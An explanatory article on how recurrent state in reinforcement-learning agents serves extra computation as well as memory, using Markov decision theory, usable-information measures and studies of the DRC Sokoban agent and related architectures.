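# Recurrent state used for computation rather than for remembering the past

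## What is recurrent state, and why would an agent that sees everything need it?

Recurrent state is the array of numbers that a neural network computes at one moment and takes in again at the next. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have recurrent state. Its usual purpose is to let the agent remember things it can no longer observe. For example, a robot that has turned a corner can no longer see the door it came through, so if the door matters later, the robot has to store information about it.

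Recurrent state also lets a network use its own earlier output to continue working on an unfinished problem, even when every relevant fact is still visible. The same numbers can serve as memory and as work in progress at once, so it is easy to mistake one for the other when looking inside a trained network. The best-studied case is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where nothing is ever hidden. The theory of sequential decisions explains why recurrent state is surprising there.

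### Markov decision processes and memoryless policies

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. Here w is the state of the world, and s is the network's recurrent state. On each environment step, the agent takes an action a, the world moves from w to some w′ with probability T(w, a, w′), and the agent receives a reward R(w, a). The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on w and a, so conditioning on earlier states as well would not change them (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*).

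A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) classifies policies by how much of the past they use, from those that use the whole history of states and actions to those that assign one fixed action to each state. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone.

The standard objective is the expected discounted return, the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions and this objective, there is a classical result that goes back to the 1950s: some memoryless policy does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting state, and "every other policy" includes those with perfect recall. The current state and the chosen action fix the odds of everything that follows,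 so the best return obtainable from a state, V\*(w), depends on the state and not on how the agent got there. A policy that always picks an action with the largest value of

R(w, a) + γ Σ T(w, a, w′) V\*(w′), summed over w′,

therefore earns V\*(w), and knowing the past could not point to a better action.

Grand-Clément's proof bounds the return of a policy with perfect recall by first considering a game that stops after one step and gives V\* of the state reached as a final reward. From a starting state w, the expected total is at most V\*(w) for each action the policy might take, so the average over those actions is also at most V\*(w). The same bound holds if the game stops after any number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the final reward towards zero and leaves the policy's ordinary return, which is therefore at most V\*(w).

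Grand-Clément points out that history-dependent policies can also be optimal, provided they always choose one of the best actions. So finding that a strong agent uses its past in such a task would not contradict the theorem.

The theorem also covers only agents that receive the whole state, and benchmark designers sometimes leave part of it out by accident. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) discusses tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps without showing the agent how many remain. In its smallest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump to a second place for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. A policy that can't see how many steps remain can't do this, and the best it can do is never jump. An agent with recurrent state could count the steps itself.

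### When part of the world is hidden

If the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, not the state itself, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds two things to the definition of a Markov decision process: a set of possible observations and a function O(w′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state w′.

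Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. On leaving the office, it may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Any fixed rule of the form "in a hall, go east" sends the agent the wrong way in one of them, so the average time to reach the printer is infinite. The best memoryless policy chooses at random, going east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6, which eventually gets the agent out of the hall. To do well, the agent has to use what it did and saw earlier to work out which hall it is in.

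The ideal form of that memory is a belief state: a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything observed so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(w′) ∝ O(w′, a, o) Σ T(w, a, w′) b(w), summed over w.

The 1998 paper gives an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of those three. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the right-hand end, even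 though its observations all looked the same.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past. Once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would raise its expected reward, so the agent can discard the raw history.

In a fully observed task, the current observation contains everything relevant to choosing the best action. If the observation is the state itself, the belief state puts all its probability on that state, so memory that tracks the belief state adds nothing.

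### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies one update over and over:

s′ = f(s, x)

Here x is the current input, s is the recurrent state left by the previous update, and s′ is the new one. The function f has the same weights every time. After three inputs the recurrent state is

s₃ = f(f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂), x₃).

The first input can still influence s₃ after it is no longer available, which is what people mean when they call recurrent state "memory". But the expression also nests three applications of a function, which can compute things that one application cannot. This remains true even if the three inputs are identical, so that the second and third add no new information.

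Reinforcement learning research has mostly focused on the first of these. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach to partial observability as summarising a sequence of observations into a "latent Markov state", a learned substitute for the w that the agent cannot see. In this view, recurrent state is a rough, learned counterpart of the belief state, which is a reasonable way to describe the hall and the printer.

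A plain recurrent network rewrites its entire state on every update, which makes it hard to hold on to anything for long. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with this by means of gates. Its recurrent state has two parts, a cell state c and an output h, and the update is

c′ = forget ⊙ c + input ⊙ candidate

h′ = output ⊙ tanh(c′)

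where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The network computes the candidate, which is the proposed new content, and the three gates from the current input and the previous h. Each gate entry lies between 0 and 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old entry of the cell and one near 0 discards it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. An entry whose forget gate stays at 1 and whose input gate stays at 0 will sit there unchanged for as long as the gates do.

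A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, computes the same gates with convolutions, which image networks use to combine each location with its neighbours. Its recurrent state therefore keeps the layout of the picture. In a game played on a grid, the state holds a short list of numbers for each square.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner that is not a target stays there, and the level is lost. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe the game as fully observable, deterministic and PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient general algorithm. All the information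 needed to choose a good move is on the board, but finding that move can take a lot of work.

Most of the experiments use the Boxoban levels. Guez, Mirza and colleagues released these levels, along with the agent described below, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, which leaves an 8×8 area to play in. Finishing a level gives a reward of 10, putting a box on a target gives 1, taking it off gives −1, and every step gives a small penalty. An episode lasts at most 120 steps. The picture of the board doesn't show how many steps are left, so the game is not quite fully observed by the standard of Pardo and colleagues, though this should matter mainly when too few steps are left to finish.

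The levels come in three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels straight from a random generator. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small version of their own agent, with its recurrent state reset on every environment step, and kept only levels that it failed ten times out of ten. For the hard set, they did the same with a larger agent that kept its state, and ended up with 3,332 levels. Because the medium levels were chosen as ones that one particular network without memory could not solve, comparisons on them are slightly biased in favor of agents with recurrent state.

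The agent is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it a network and a reward but not the rules of the game or a separate search procedure. DRC(D,N) has a stack of D ConvLSTM layers, which it runs N times on each environment step. Each run through the stack is called a tick. Most later work examines DRC(3,3).

One environment step of DRC(3,3) goes as follows. A small convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into an array i. The recurrent part starts from the state left over from the previous environment step, s_old, and performs three ticks on the same i:

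tick 1: s₁ = f(s_old, i)

tick 2: s₂ = f(s₁, i)

tick 3: s_new = f(s₂, i)

Each application of f runs through three layers in order. Each layer takes the encoded board, its own recurrent state from the previous tick, and the current output of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it takes the top layer's output from the previous tick instead. After the third tick, a small ordinary network takes the top layer's output and the encoded board, and produces probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

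Three ticks of three layers make nine layers of sequential computation per action, not counting the encoder and the final read-out. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give the general count as D·N for D layers and N ticks. Without the link from the top layer back to the bottom one, the longest chain of dependent layers within a step would be five instead of nine, with three layers from going up the stack once and one from each of the other two ticks. The nine layers need only three sets of weights because the ticks share them. This is weight-tied depth, which comes from applying the same layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones.

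Then the environment carries out the move, and s_new becomes s_old for the next step. State that passes from one environment step to the next in this way is called carried state. It lets the computation continue across moves instead of restarting with each one. By the fifth action, up to 45 layers of processing separate the first board from the choice of action. The board changes little in that time, since each move alters at most three squares: the one the player leaves, the one the player enters, and the one that receives a pushed box. Work done on the earlier board therefore mostly still applies to the current one.

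### A maze that hides something and a board that does not

It helps to compare two tasks. In the first, an agent at the start of a corridor sees a red or green light for a single frame. It then walks to a fork, where it should go left if the light was red and right if it was green. The fork looks the same in both cases, so if the two colours are equally common, no memoryless policy can be right more than half the time. A larger network or more computation on the last picture wouldn't help, because that picture doesn't show which colour the light was. The agent has to remember one bit of information from the first frame, and recurrent state is the natural place to keep it.

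The second task is a Sokoban level. Every frame shows the walls, the boxes, the targets and the player. Apart from indicating how much time has passed, earlier frames don't help the agent choose its next push, because the current frame already shows the result of every earlier move. If the agent's recurrent state were erased halfway through a level, it could still recover every fact about the puzzle from the board.

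The classical theorem implies that a Sokoban agent needs no memory. Yet when Guez and colleagues compared architectures on Sokoban, the DRC solved more levels than any feedforward network they tried, including one with about 25 times as many parameters. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz et al., 2026) cites several earlier projects that used history-dependent policies on other supposedly fully observed tasks, and suggests that a limit on computation may affect an agent much as partial observability does. The theorem establishes that a good memoryless policy exists among all possible functions from boards to moves. It does not establish whether nine layers are enough to compute that function, or what is stored in the recurrent state of a network trained on a game with nothing to remember.

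## How can stored history and extra computation be defined apart?

An agent's recurrent state always depends on past observations, because each update starts from the result of the one before. This is true both of a network that has recorded the colour of a light and of one that began working out a route on the first frame and is still working on it at the third. Testing for this dependence therefore can't distinguish stored history from extra computation.

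Dependence on the past can also be useless. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven memory architectures on small arcade games that come in pairs, one version showing the whole state and the other hiding part of it. They measured each frame's influence on the agent's final estimates of future reward by taking the gradient of those estimates with respect to the frame. In the fully observed versions, the correct estimate depends only on the last frame, and the networks had a bypass that let the policy ignore memory. The first two thirds of the episode still had a significant influence in every game.

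Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". Gradients don't show whether the stored state is a half-finished plan or a useless leftover, so some of the smearing could in principle have been planning. But every memory architecture did worse than a network with no memory when averaged over the fully observed games, so leftovers seem the more likely explanation.

A useful definition therefore has to ask what the recurrent state adds to the current observation.

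### What the state adds to the current observation

Let o be the current observation, s the recurrent state that the agent brings into the step, and A\* the best action given everything the agent has observed so far. (If several actions tie, a fixed rule picks one of them.) The entropy H(A\* | o) is the average uncertainty about A\*, in bits, that remains once o is known. The conditional mutual information

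I(s; A\* | o) = H(A\* | o) − H(A\* | o, s)

is the part of that uncertainty that s removes.

In the maze with the red or green light, the picture at the fork gives no clue about the colour, so H(A\* | o) is 1 bit. A state that reliably records the colour reduces this uncertainty to 0, so I(s; A\* | o) is 1 bit. If the record is right only 90% of the time, I(s; A\* | o) falls to about 0.53 bits.

In a fully observed task, o determines A\*, so both terms on the right are 0 and I(s; A\* | o) = 0 whatever s contains. The value is positive exactly when the state holds stored history that bears on the best action.

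The state may still hold history that doesn't affect which action is best. For instance, a Sokoban agent's state could record which squares the player has walked over. This counts as stored history because the board doesn't show it, but it doesn't help the agent choose the next push.

The definition also depends on A\* being the best action, not the action the agent is about to take. Suppose two routes are equally good and the agent chose one of them ten steps ago. The agent's state will then predict its next move better than the board does, even though the board contains everything needed to find a best move.

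The difference between stored history and extra computation is easy to overlook, because researchers usually look for plans by predicting the agent's own behaviour. In their first study of the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They count a plan as "causally represented" if a simple model can decode it from the network's activations and if editing those activations changes the agent's actions to match. A plan can pass both tests whether the network worked it out just now or twenty steps ago. The tests also don't show whether the network could work it out again from the board.

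Shannon's measure gives a clear criterion for stored history, but it does not measure computation. If the recurrent state s starts blank and the network fills it by processing o, then o determines s, so s adds no Shannon information about anything beyond what o contains, however many layers of processing produced it. More generally, for any function t, t(X) contains at most as much information about Y as X does (the data processing inequality).

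*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three apparent paradoxes of information theory. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical theory implies that the large trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. To such an observer, a Sokoban board and its solution are equally informative.

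### What a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They start from a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, which they call a predictive family. (𝒱 is unrelated to the value function V\*.) Each predictor f takes some side information x, or a blank ∅, and returns a probability distribution over an unknown quantity Y. The set could contain all linear models, or all networks of a certain size.

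The set has to meet one condition, "optional ignorance". If some predictor in 𝒱 returns the distribution P for some input, then 𝒱 must also contain a predictor that returns P for every input, including the blank. This ensures that extra information never makes the best available prediction worse. The definitions are then

H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that predictors f in 𝒱 can reach

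I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

The second quantity is the usable information that X gives about Y. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller 𝒱, unlike mutual information, it can increase when X is processed.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so both contain the same Shannon information about, for example, the message's topic. But for predictors that can handle ordinary language and can't break the cipher, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information. The inequality still holds because it is a theorem about Shannon information,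 which is different from usable information.

An agent has two sources of information, the observation and the recurrent state, so the definition needs a conditional form. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply one by giving the predictor a constant in place of any source it is not allowed to use. Applied to an agent, this becomes

I_𝒱(s → A\* | o) = H_𝒱(A\* | o) − H_𝒱(A\* | o, s)

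This is the same expression as before, but with limited predictors. In a fully observed task, the Shannon version is always 0, whereas this one can be positive because a limited predictor may fail to find A\* from o alone but succeed when it also has s.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate the quantity by training two probes, simple models that predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. One probe receives the baseline, here o, and a block of zeros. The other receives the baseline and the activations under study, here s. The estimate is the difference between the two probes' losses.

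A more common method scores one probe on s alone and another on o alone, then takes the difference. This difference can be badly misleading. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation of text that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so the representation would score worse than the word alone, even though it contains exactly the information the word lacks. The same would happen to a recurrent state that held only the difficult part of a plan.

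The choice of method also affects real results. In the language model ELMo, the common method gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop was in information the word already contained.

The result also depends on 𝒱, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct choice. For an agent, a natural choice is whatever the network can compute in one environment step, since that is the computation that has to use s. A linear probe is usually much weaker. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if it encodes the relevant quantity very nonlinearly. For example, a network might store the colour of the light in whether two units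 agree, with each unit on half the time for either colour. A linear probe would then do no better than chance, but the agent might use the colour easily. So a failed linear probe doesn't show that the state contains no history.

### A path of twelve cells and a light that went out

Suppose an agent stands at the entrance to a one-way path 12 cells long, and the picture shows the whole path. The last cell is equally likely to hold an exit or a pit, and the agent should enter the path only if it holds an exit. The network runs three ticks per environment step. Information moves one cell per tick inside the network, and the agent's choice depends only on what has reached its own cell.

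Without carried state, the recurrent state starts blank on every step, so three ticks bring in information from only the nearest three cells. The agent could wait at the entrance for a hundred steps, and its choice would still not depend on the twelfth cell, even though that cell is visible the whole time. If the agent walks in, it will detect a pit only from three cells away, which is too late on a one-way path.

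With carried state, information from cell 12 reaches cell 9 by the end of the first step, cell 6 by the end of the second, cell 3 by the end of the third, and the agent by the end of the fourth. The network covers all 12 cells using the same weights and the same three ticks per step.

In the maze, by contrast, the agent could not work out what colour the light was from the picture of the fork, no matter how many ticks it spent processing it.

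The table shows how many bits the carried state adds to the current picture, for predictors with different amounts of computation. The values hold if the maze agent has recorded the colour correctly, in a form all of these predictors can read.

| Situation | 3 ticks | 12 ticks | Unlimited (Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, at the start of steps 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path, at the start of step 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
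| Light, at the fork | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start of step 4, a predictor with three ticks can't do anything useful with the picture alone, but it can finish working out the answer if it also has the carried state. A predictor with twelve ticks can find the answer from the picture, so it doesn't need the state. The path and the light therefore give the same result for the weakest predictor but different results once the predictor has enough computation.

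The first row shows that this kind of test can miss half-finished work. At the start of steps 2 and 3, the state already contains progress toward an answer, but three more ticks are not enough to reach one, so the state's usable information about the best action is still 0.

The Sokoban network has a mechanism similar to the one in the example. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found groups of convolution weights that extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Working from both ends would close a 12-cell gap in six ticks, or two environment steps. The real network can also spread information faster than one square per tick, because each tick runs three layers and Guez and colleagues added a connection that sends a summary of the whole board to every square. So the example shows why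 carrying state helps, but its numbers are not an estimate of how fast the Sokoban network plans.

### Results carried over from earlier steps

Each use of recurrent state can be found almost without the other. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of stored history. It studies worlds in which each state leads to exactly one next state and the agent gets only noisy observations. If no two states lead to the same next state, the ideal memory only has to keep one running score for each possible state, move each score to the next state as the world changes, and add the log-likelihood of each new observation.

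Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states and never changes, and a sensor identifies the state correctly 80% of the time. One reading gives odds of 4 to 1. Three readings that agree give odds of 64 to 1, and no amount of computation on the third reading alone would produce those odds.

Ghugare and colleagues built policies at the other extreme. Their recurrent state starts at zero on every environment step, and the network then updates it several times on the same input. The state can't hold anything from earlier environment steps, so whatever it contributes is extra computation.

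The path example at the start of step 4 fits neither description. The recurrent state holds something the network worked out on earlier steps, which has persisted through time like the colour of the light. But the current picture still contains everything needed to work it out again. A carried-over result is a partly or fully computed answer like this one, which the agent keeps from earlier steps but could recompute from the current observation.

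Computer scientists call storing a computed result for reuse memoization. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, review evidence that people do this too. Someone who has just worked out that 37 × 24 is 888 can give the answer again without repeating the multiplication, even though the question contains all the information needed to recompute it. Ghugare and colleagues do not include this use of memory in their policies, but they mention storing anticipated computation as a direction for future work.

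In the Sokoban network, the carried-over result is a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that certain channels of the recurrent state, which they call path channels, hold future moves. Each channel has one number per square, and a high number means a box on that square will later move in the channel's direction. The board contains enough information to work out such a plan at any time, but the agent relies heavily on the copy it carries. Removing what the path channels had kept from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%.

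*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) gives a more mathematical case from continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. The best control depends on how the total future cost would change if the state of the world shifted slightly, a quantity control theorists call the co-state. If a recurrent state starts at the right value and follows the co-state's equation of motion, the policy acts optimally at every moment, provided that the world is fully observable and the cost on the controls is quadratic.

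Along an optimal path, however, the current state of the world and the time determine the co-state. The policy carries forward a quantity it could in principle recalculate at any moment, though this might require solving a hard optimisation problem.

Leeftink and colleagues also tested whether trained networks hold this quantity in a usable form. On a stabilisation task for which they could compute the true co-states, they compared how well a linear model could predict them from the recurrent state and from the state of the world. Most networks trained on reward alone did not exceed the world-state baseline, but nearly all did after training with an additional loss that pushed the recurrent state towards the co-state. So a network that could hold such a quantity won't necessarily learn to do so from reward alone.

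### Is a carried-over result simply memory?

One could reasonably object that all of this is just memory, and as a description of the mechanism, that is correct. The network computed a plan, kept it for a while and then used it. In an LSTM, the same forget gates would preserve a plan or a colour, and someone who only saw an entry of the cell stay constant could not tell which it held.

But the two kinds of content differ in what the agent loses if someone erases them. At the fork, erasing the colour forces the agent to guess, because no later picture shows the colour again. On the path, erasing the state puts the network back where it was on the first step, which loses time but no information about the task. If the agent waits, it has the answer again four steps later.

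Stored history and extra computation also differ in whether the current input can expose an error. If the state has the wrong colour, nothing at the fork can reveal the mistake. If a plan runs through a wall, the wall is still visible on the board, so a network that keeps processing the board may correct the plan.

The time lost can still make the agent fail. A Sokoban agent that has lost its plan may push a box into a corner before rebuilding the plan, which makes the level unsolvable. A lower solve rate after a state reset therefore doesn't prove that the state held history. Experiments also have to check whether the agent recovers when the board stays unchanged.

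The table below lists what we would expect to see under each use. "Stored history" means history that affects which action is best. For extra computation, the relevant state is the one partway through a step, after some ticks on the current picture.

| | Stored history | Extra computation | Carried-over result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Colour of a light that has gone out | Ticks within one step, from a blank state | Route worked out over several earlier steps |
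| Shannon information beyond the current picture | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usable information for a suitably limited predictor | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Usable information for a predictor with ample computation | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasing the state between steps | Permanent loss | No loss | Loss until the network has redone the work |
| More ticks on the current picture, from a blank state | No help | Better choices | Can replace the lost result |

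Drawing the line at what the agent could recompute is difficult because it depends on how much computation one allows. Suppose an agent sees a long random password once, and afterwards sees only an encrypted copy that determines the password uniquely. By Shannon's criterion, the remembered password is then redundant. But if breaking the cipher would take longer than the age of the universe, an agent that forgets the password can't recover it, just as an agent that forgets the colour of the light can't recover that, so the password is stored history for all practical purposes.

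The distinction therefore needs a stated limit on computation, and cases near that limit can be classified either way. Boxoban levels are well within this limit, because an ordinary search program can solve them from the current picture. A Sokoban plan that the agent carries from step to step is thus a carried-over result in practice as well as in principle.

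## Why do agents trained on fully observed tasks come to rely on recurrent state?

A Sokoban agent could recompute its plan from the board on every step, but trained agents carry a plan forward in their recurrent state and play much worse without it. The most natural explanation is that one step doesn't allow enough computation to find a good plan, so it helps to reuse computation from earlier steps. But the task may also not be as fully observed as it seems, and training may produce networks that rely on recurrent state even when the task doesn't require it.

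### When one step is not enough

The classical theorem about memoryless policies doesn't limit how long a policy may take to choose an action, but Ghugare and colleagues add a limit. They represent a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads the state as a string of bits and outputs one of two actions. A policy is t-bounded if it outputs an action within t(n) steps on every input of n bits. They also cap the length of the machine's program at K bits, where K can be very large but doesn't grow with n.

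The Policy Hierarchy Theorem compares a time limit t(n) with a tighter limit g(n) that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). For any such pair of reasonably well-behaved functions, there is an MDP in which an optimal policy runs in time proportional to t(n), while every policy limited to g(n) does worse by an arbitrarily large margin.

The proof builds an MDP in which every fast policy performs poorly. Each state consists of the program of some machine M, followed by padding. Another machine, D, simulates M on that same state and gives the opposite answer. The agent receives 0 for agreeing with D and −R for disagreeing, and the episode ends after one action. Simulating M takes longer than running it, but with enough padding the simulation still fits within the looser time limit. For any policy that obeys the tighter limit, a state containing that policy's own program occurs with probability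 1/(2^(K+1) − 2). In that state the policy disagrees with D and receives −R. Its expected return is therefore at most −R/(2^(K+1) − 2), and increasing R makes this bound arbitrarily low.

This MDP is fully observed and each episode lasts one step, so memory could not help. The fast policies fail only because they do too little computation.

A second theorem concerns tasks longer than those in training. The states have the same form, but a correct answer removes the last bit of the padding and a wrong one ends the episode. The agent earns a reward only if it answers correctly until no padding is left, so more padding means a longer task. If training covers only short strings, a fast policy can score perfectly by storing the correct answers in a table, as long as the table fits within the limit on program length. On infinitely many longer strings, the policy fails for the same reason as before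 and earns nothing.

The theorems show that such tasks exist, but they don't show that Sokoban is one of them, because they describe how computing time grows with the size of the input, and a Boxoban board always has the same size. They still resolve the puzzle in principle, and they make it clearer how a limit on computation could act like partial observability. If two boards require different moves but a network can't distinguish them within one step, the network is in the same position as the agent looking for the printer, which couldn't distinguish the two identical halls.

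For their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a stripped-down relative of the LSTM called the interpolation recurrent unit (IRU). Its update is

c′ = f ⊙ c + (1 − f) ⊙ candidate

where the gate f and the candidate both depend on the input and the current c. IRU-(N) applies this update N times per environment step, always starting from zero. They tested it on 31 tasks, 25 of them from OGBench, a benchmark made up mostly of simulated robot control. The others were grid puzzles: boxpick, in which an agent carries boxes to targets, and Lights Out, in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours.

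Going from one update to ten raised success rates up to tenfold on the harder tasks, though five updates were often enough in the puzzles. Ghugare and colleagues also compared IRU-(10) with a plain feedforward network of similar size and with a deep residual network (ResNet), which used about twice the computation and five times the parameters. On one version of boxpick with four boxes, the IRU's final success rate was 99.6%, the ResNet's was 98.8% and the plain network's was 34.1%. On a 4×5 Lights Out board, the IRU reached 72.3%, the ResNet 0.3% and the plain network 1.6%.

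If computation per step were the bottleneck, we would expect the boxpick result but not the Lights Out result, where the ResNet had more computation than the IRU and solved almost nothing. Repeating one operation probably suits Lights Out because the puzzle's solution is repetitive. The gates also matter, since extra updates did not bring the same benefit when Ghugare and colleagues looped a residual block instead of a gated one.

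More computation could also help indirectly, by making the agent explore better and collect more useful data. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second agent on data that the first had collected. Performance improved most when the learner used five updates, even though the collector used only one and performed poorly. In the reverse case, a learner with one update did worse than an ordinary one-update agent, even though its data came from a better agent. Learning from another agent's data is harder in general, so the reverse result is weaker evidence, but the first result suggests that most of the gain comes from what the network can compute.

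*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of depth from that of shared weights more cleanly. Its policy applies one transformer block up to 16 times per environment step and carries no state to the next step. On 20 OGBench tasks, a single application of the block succeeded 33.0% of the time, a stack of 16 different blocks 68.5%, and the looped block 69.7%, so depth explains nearly all of the gain. On Boxoban, a set of Sokoban levels, the single application learned essentially nothing, and the looped block solved about twice as many levels as the 16 different blocks, which have 16 times as many parameters. Depth therefore helps in Sokoban, and sharing weights across that depth seems to help further.

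### Spreading the work over several steps

These networks all do their extra computation within a step. An agent that carries state between steps can also plan while it walks, which loses less reward than standing still to plan. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with a discount factor of 0.97, so each step spent waiting reduces the value of the reward still to come by about 3%. Planning on the way to the first box adds no delay, because the agent has to take those steps anyway.

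How much this helps depends on when the difficult decisions arise. In boxpick, Ghugare and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by temporarily using one update per step instead of five. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode, when the agent may be unable to recover from a wrong choice, and fell towards zero near the end. This timing is a problem for an agent that relies on carried state, because the state has had the least time to build up at the beginning. That may be why the Sokoban network sometimes "paces" in cycles at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewards this habit.

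In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured how far carried state can replace depth within a step. Their Sokoban networks resemble the DRC but make only one pass through their layers per environment step. Each layer contains one or more parallel ConvLSTM modules, called experts. A fixed amount of computation per step can go to many narrow layers or to a few layers with wide or numerous experts. They trained networks of both kinds, with and without carried state, for 50 million environment steps. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unfiltered test levels solved by the best arrangement at each depth.

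| Layers per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget, state carried | 86.0 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.0 |
| Small budget, no carried state | 3.2 | 30.5 | 59.6 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Large budget, state carried | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 88.6 |
| Large budget, no carried state | 4.6 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

At each budget, a single layer with carried state beat every network without it. The single layer without carried state solved under 5% of levels even with 58 parallel experts, so more parallel computation did not make up for the lack of sequential computation. This fits the example of the twelve-cell path, since each layer combines a square only with its immediate neighbours.

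If carried state lets a shallow network finish planning on later steps, its plans should start out worse than a deeper network's and then catch up. Anokhin and colleagues trained probes to predict where the agent would go from each square. The four-layer network's plans were more complete at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. A one-layer network closed most, but not all, of its gap to an eight-layer network.

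The comparison may be unfair, because a ConvLSTM without carried state contains components it can't use. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with simpler convolutional modules, where the only architectural difference was one connection from the previous step's output. The recurrent networks still stopped benefiting from added depth earlier than the non-recurrent ones.

That doesn't quite mean they needed less depth. At the large budget with 16 layers, the networks with and without carried state had the same number and width of experts, yet the one with carried state did worse, 88.6% against 93.0%. It could have matched the other by not using its state, so the shortfall must come from training. Agents like these are usually trained by truncated backpropagation through time, which traces errors back through only a limited number of steps. *Exploring the Promise and Limits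 of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber, 2023) explains that this loses any credit that belongs to earlier steps. Anokhin and colleagues truncate at 20 steps and acknowledge that deep recurrent updates may be hard to train this way. This difficulty weakens the claim about the best depth, but it can't explain why one layer with carried state beats every network without it.

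A similar trade-off appears in language models. With an attention window of 128 tokens, a two-layer model with carried state predicted text about as well as a 16-layer model without it. This result is harder to interpret, because the state can also carry information from text before the window, which is ordinary memory.

### The gap shrinks with training

In the original DRC experiments, Guez and colleagues reported that after a billion environment steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, a large ResNet 96%, and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) 92%. An LSTM with the same stack of three layers and three ticks, but a flat state instead of one laid out like the board, solved only 74%. It did worse than two networks with no carried state, so carrying state is not enough by itself if the state doesn't suit the computation.

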